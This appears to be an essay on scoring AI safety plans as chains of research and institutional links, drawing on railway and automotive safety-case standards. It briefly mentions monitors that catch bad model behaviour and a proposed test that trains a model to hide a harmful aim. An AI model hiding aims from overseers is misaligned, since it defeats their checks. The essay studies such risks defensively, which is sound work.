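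The two sides can agree that both kinds of work are necessary and still disagree about which deserves more effort. Let b be the chance that researchers find adequate safety practices, and c the chance that developers then follow them. If superintelligence is coming, the chance of avoiding disaster by this route is b × c. If b is 60% and c is 20%, the product is 12%. Raising b by ten percentage points would bring the product to 14%, while raising c by ten would bring it to 18%. If the starting figures were reversed, technical work would be worth more. The choice also depends on how much effort each improvement takes, and research that makes safety practices cheaper can raise c as well as b.

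### Evidence that would separate the two views

Adoption rates would help settle the dispute. Suppose that researchers publish a safeguard that uses 2% of a developer's computing power and doesn't increase sales. If every frontier developer adopts it within months, without a new law or a recent scandal, solutions with little overhead probably do spread by themselves. If several developers still haven't adopted it a year later, Casper's case gets stronger. OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses far more than 2%, but it came after serious incidents, so it is weak evidence of what developers would do without them.

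Investigators could also sort AI incidents by whether a known precaution would have prevented them. The incidents of 2026 include both kinds. A contractor failed to follow the established practice of sealing off the test environment in Anthropic's case, whereas OpenAI's long-horizon model required a new kind of monitor. A larger set of cases could show which kind of failure is more common, though small incidents may have different causes from a catastrophe.

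Casper believes that current alignment methods are probably good enough, and tests on more capable models could help check this. Researchers could train a model to hide a harmful aim, apply the best available methods, and see whether the aim survives. If the methods kept working as models became more capable, Casper would have a better case for moving effort from technical work to institutions. Repeated failures would strengthen the case for technical work and give governments a reason to secure more time for it.

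## How an audit should score links that no research fills

An auditor can leave the dispute between Casper and his critics open, but still has to decide how to record links that depend on executives and governments. The four main options are to leave these links out of scope, to count them as research gaps, to report research coverage as conditional on them, and to score each link's research component separately from the rest.

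### One plan scored four ways

Suppose a plan has six links and needs all of them. Three are research problems: tests that find dangerous capabilities, a training method that works, and a monitor that catches bad behaviour. Each holds with a probability of 0.9. The other three require the weights to stay secure (0.5), the company to pause when it should (0.4), and a regulator to enforce the rules (0.6). These probabilities are only illustrative, and each assumes that all the earlier links hold.

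Research links only: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

All six links: 0.73 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 9%

An auditor who leaves out the last three links reports 73%. This can be reasonable if the reader is a funder who only pays for research and knows what the audit omits. The auditor also avoids judging things outside their expertise. But anyone who reads 73% as the plan's chance of success overestimates it by a factor of eight.

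The narrow audit also overstates the value of further research. Raising one research link from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 8 percentage points to the narrow audit's estimate but only about 1 point to the full chain. Raising pausing, which the narrow audit leaves out, from 0.4 to 0.5 adds about 2 points to the full chain. Work on pausing is therefore the better investment unless it costs more than 2.25 times as much. Even if all three research links were perfect, the plan would have only a 12% chance of success.

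Counting the other links as research gaps at least puts them on the list. This works well when a link contains a neglected technical problem, such as the inspection equipment for a treaty, but it works badly for pausing. The audit would first mark three of the six links as covered. A funder might then pay for excellent papers on when companies should pause, how to guard weights and how to enforce rules. Coverage would rise to 100%, but if no company or regulator acted on the papers, the plan's chance of success would still be 9%.

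An auditor who reports coverage conditionally would write, "If the weights stay secure, the company pauses when it should and regulators enforce the rules, this plan has a 73% chance." This is accurate, and the auditor doesn't have to predict what any board or government will do. But people who repeat the figure may drop the conditions. The sentence also doesn't show how likely the conditions are, and it would be just as true if the company were 1% likely to pause as if it were 99% likely.

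Scoring the two parts separately takes more work but can reveal useful research that the other methods miss. Suppose the 0.5 for security is the product of a 0.8 chance that suitable hardware is ready in time and a 0.625 chance that, if it is, the developer pays for it, installs it and vets its staff. Perfect hardware research would raise the security link to 0.625 and the whole plan from 8.7% to 10.9%, more than twice the gain from perfecting one of the three research links. A research-only audit would have left out the security link, which contains the most valuable research in this example.

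Separate scores have their own problems. Auditors may split the same link differently, and readers may average the two scores instead of multiplying them. A link with a 90% chance on the research side and a 10% chance on the other has a 9% chance of holding, but the average of the two scores is 50%.

An audit should probably keep separate scores in the full record and use the conditional sentence as the headline, with the weakest condition named in it. A funder could then quickly see what the plan depends on and look up whether research would help.

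The result also depends on how the links are related. If the same political alarm would make a company guard its weights, pause and accept regulation, the three links might all hold or all fail. With a 0.4 chance that all three hold, the plan would have a 29% chance of success (0.73 × 0.4). The auditor should record the shared cause, since raising its chance from 0.4 to 0.5 would add about 7 percentage points.

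### How engineers record conditions they can't meet

Engineers in other industries have faced a similar problem for decades. A supplier can make a good brake controller, but it is safe only if the car maker installs it properly.

Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with claims in rectangles and references to evidence in circles. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) has a separate symbol for assumptions, an oval with the letter A, and defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The claim it is attached to and the whole argument beneath that claim depend on the assumption, but the diagram contains no support for it.

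GSN has a different symbol for a claim that still needs support from another module of the argument, even if nobody yet knows which one. By default, a claim marked this way appears in a published list of what the argument needs from outside.

The choice of symbol would matter in an AI safety plan because readers may assume that somebody has dealt with "the weights are secure" if the planner puts it in an oval. Marking it as a claim awaiting support would show them that the work isn't finished.

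GSN passes the claim to another module, not to a person or company, so somebody still has to find out who will make it true. If an engineer can't find enough evidence for a claim, SCSC recommends weakening the claim until the evidence supports it, then checking every higher claim that relies on it. In the example, "this plan prevents a catastrophe" might become "this plan prevents a catastrophe if nobody steals the weights".

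The car industry assigns responsibility more clearly. Suppliers often develop a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle, and whoever builds the part into a vehicle has to check them. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, which accompanies the company's chips, calls this party the "System Integrator" and requires it to verify and fulfil every assumption about how the chip will be used.

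*Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, uses the example of wheel loaders, construction machines that lift material in a bucket. A loader's software moves the lifting arm to a preset position and is guaranteed to stop it within 0.04 radians (about 2 degrees) of that position, provided that the angle sensor and the rest of the machine are accurate enough.

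The engineers then put the software in two machines. The smaller one often works outside construction sites on tasks that need precision, so they give it a better sensor and a check that the stored position hasn't changed by accident. The giant one doesn't meet the accuracy assumption, but it works on closed sites and needs less precision, so they drop the accuracy requirement from its safety argument. Whether a false assumption is dangerous depends on the setting, so an audit needs to record what would happen if a link failed.

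*Certify the Uncertified* (2022), a short paper about reusing existing software in cars, interprets the standard as calling for an impact analysis when an assumption doesn't fit the vehicle. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier's safety argument is no longer valid if the car maker violates its assumptions. The part might still work perfectly, but the argument no longer shows that it is safe in that car.

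This system depends on the supplier thinking of the right assumptions. Šljivo and colleagues complain that ISO 26262 requires engineers to validate their assumptions but gives little guidance on how. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends that engineers also argue that their list of assumptions is complete. An assessor can then check whether the supplier has considered how the part fits into the system, and whether the manufacturer has considered where people will use it. Following a standard's procedure isn't always enough, because the standard may itself rest on an outdated assumption, for example that safety functions are simple.

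Railway signalling has the clearest rule for conditions that nobody has fulfilled yet. NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), the Dutch publication of the European standard EN 50129, calls them safety-related application conditions. They include maintenance procedures, operating instructions and limits on which software versions can work together. CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026) has replaced this edition.

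Under the 2018 rules, a condition stays open until somebody deals with it. For example, one supplier might make a device that operates signals, another might build it into a control system for a whole class of stations, and a third might install that system at one station. Any condition that the first two suppliers haven't fulfilled goes into the next safety case. The last safety case must show that every condition is either "fulfilled or correctly addressed to operation and maintenance".

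The railway duty holder, the organisation responsible for using the system or building it into a larger one, then receives the safety case and an independent assessor's report and decides whether to accept the system. If nobody has taken responsibility for one of the conditions, the safety case is incomplete and the duty holder has grounds to refuse the system.

*Safety-related Application Conditions* (Bitsch and Gough, 2012) describes how the signalling company Thales handles the challenges of writing and using these conditions, which Bitsch and Gough call "a tight line between safety and effort". A long list of trivial conditions could make the few important ones easy to miss, so an audit of an AI safety plan should probably focus on links whose failure would defeat the plan or one of its main routes.

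AI safety plans also have no equivalent of the railway duty holder, who wants the signalling system but can refuse it if the safety case is inadequate. No one is in a position to reject a whole AI safety plan because one of its conditions has no owner. A plan can also assign a condition to the Chinese government or a rival company's board, although neither has agreed to anything. The audit therefore has to record who is responsible for each condition and whether they have accepted the job.

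### A six-field audit entry

A useful entry needs six fields: the link, the responsible actor, the research component and its coverage, evidence that the rest holds, the date of the last check, and what happens if the link is false. Here is an entry for the security of Anthropic's model weights, based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Link | Once Anthropic's best model can replace a top researcher, its weights have roughly SL4 protection, enough to stop most standard operations by leading states |
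| Responsible actor | Anthropic's board. Not accepted as a binding condition: version 3.0 of the company's policy moved this level to its recommendations for the whole industry |
| Research component and its coverage | Confidential computing, tamper-resistant chips and hardware limits on outgoing data. Partly covered: designs exist, but commercial chips still had gaps in March 2026 |
| Evidence that the rest holds | Weak. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects and delayed pretraining partly to improve security, but developers' actual security levels aren't public |
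| Date of last check | Early December 2026, using public documents; check again before the delayed pretraining begins |
| Effect if false | Thieves can run and retrain the model without safeguards. Anthropic's monitoring and pauses no longer contain the danger, and its lead may disappear |

The row for the responsible actor shows a problem that a coverage score would hide. Anthropic accepted responsibility for this condition until February 2026, when it passed that responsibility to the industry as a whole, which has no board that could accept it. Research on secure chips could have improved that same month without fixing this problem.

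The date matters for the same reason. An entry from January 2026 would have been out of date by the end of February. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and revoke the certification as soon as evidence invalidates the case. An auditor of a safety plan usually has no certification to revoke, but can reopen an entry when a company changes its policy, a regulator loses its budget or a government leaves an agreement.

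The entry should also state how many routes to safety the link affects. Some links affect every route and others only one, much as Šljivo and colleagues distinguish assumptions that must hold in every machine from those that matter only in some. Stolen weights would undermine most of the routes in the plans by Bowman and Google DeepMind. Without a treaty, Plan A would fail, but Plan C would still be available because it doesn't depend on one.

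An auditor could fill in most of the entry without giving probabilities. "Not accepted", "partly covered" and "weak" are enough to show that the link needs attention and that chip research alone won't fix it.

### Existing maps and ratings

Maps of AI safety research tend to omit these links or turn them into research questions. UK AISI's 2025 alignment agenda and Reuel and colleagues' 2024 catalogue focus on technical problems, so they hardly cover whether a company is willing to act on the results.

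Barnett and Scher's 2025 agenda covers much more politics, but mostly as research questions. A funder who used only its list of questions as a checklist could count a political problem as covered because it had been well studied.

An advantage of rating developers is that each grade applies to a particular company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives credit for stating the assumptions behind safeguards, which is close to conditional reporting. A developer with poor security could earn that credit by stating that its safeguards assume secure weights. It might lose marks on other criteria, but this credit doesn't show that the assumption is true.

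The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades more of what companies do. Its summer 2025 edition rated seven developers in six areas, including governance and accountability, and none got better than a D for existential safety. The separate grades are useful, but the index also averages them into an overall grade, which can hide the fact that a plan is likely to fail. The six probabilities in the example above average 70%, but the plan has only a 9% chance of success.

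The 2026 study of AI governance in twenty middle powers comes closest to scoring testing separately from the duty to act on the results. It recorded whether each jurisdiction had a body to evaluate AI and whether the law attached consequences to that body's findings. The law rarely did, which a single score for "AI testing" would have hidden. An audit could score companies the same way, by asking whether the developer runs the test and who has to act on the result.

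### Can research auditors judge politics?

One objection is that research auditors aren't qualified to judge politics. An expert in interpretability has no special insight into how the Senate will vote or what a chief executive will do under pressure. Readers could also trust a bad political forecast more than they should because it appears in a technical audit.

Much of an audit entry doesn't require a forecast. An auditor can look up whether a board has accepted a condition, whether a regulator has a budget and whether a law covers internal use of AI. If the auditor finds no evidence, recording "unknown" is useful because readers then know not to treat the condition as met.

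The audit still requires some judgement, because Anthropic's documented six-week delay doesn't establish whether it would pause for six months. For such questions, the audit should bring in people who know the institution and name whoever made each judgement.

Clymer and colleagues also suggest that outside experts prepare a "risk case" that argues against the developer's safety case, so that evaluators hear both sides. They worry that safety cases omit important dangers and that evaluators don't notice. For a political link, former officials or company employees could explain how the responsible actor might back out. The auditor would then have specific problems to investigate, such as a clause that lets the board amend its promise.

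Independence may be harder to secure than expertise. An auditor who relies on a developer for money or access to models may hesitate to write that the developer's board hasn't accepted a condition. The named-actor field makes this more awkward because it identifies who is responsible. Publishing the evidence would help because outsiders could challenge an overly generous entry even without access to the models.

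### Do invented probabilities mislead?

Small errors in an auditor's guesses can make a plan's overall score badly wrong, even when each guess seems reasonable. If an auditor sets each of six probabilities 10% too low, their product will be only about half as large as it should be (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). Splitting links too finely can also make a plan look worse than it is. An auditor might divide a link with a 50% chance into five steps, guess 80% for each, and end up with 33%.

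Giving these links ranges helps an audit check which conclusions hold across all the values. Suppose the chance of good security is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, of pausing from 0.2 to 0.6, and of enforcement from 0.4 to 0.8. The plan's chance of success then lies between about 2% and 24%. Even the top of this range is far below the 73% from the research links alone.

A given increase in probability helps most when it goes to the least likely link. All three ranges stay below 0.9, so adding ten points to any non-research link would help more than adding them to a research link. But the ranges overlap, so the auditor can't conclude that pausing deserves attention before security or enforcement. The figures also don't show which improvement would take the fewest resources.

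Funders would still be guessing if the audit left out the numbers. A funder who pays for a fourth monitoring project instead of a security programme is already judging which matters more. Numbers make that judgement easier to challenge, as long as the auditor explains where they came from.

When an auditor has no basis even for a range of probabilities, it is better not to invent one. The framework by Clymer and colleagues makes it optional to assign probabilities to the parts of a safety case. The railway rule for application conditions doesn't need probabilities either, because the test is whether somebody has fulfilled each condition or passed it to the people who will operate and maintain the system.
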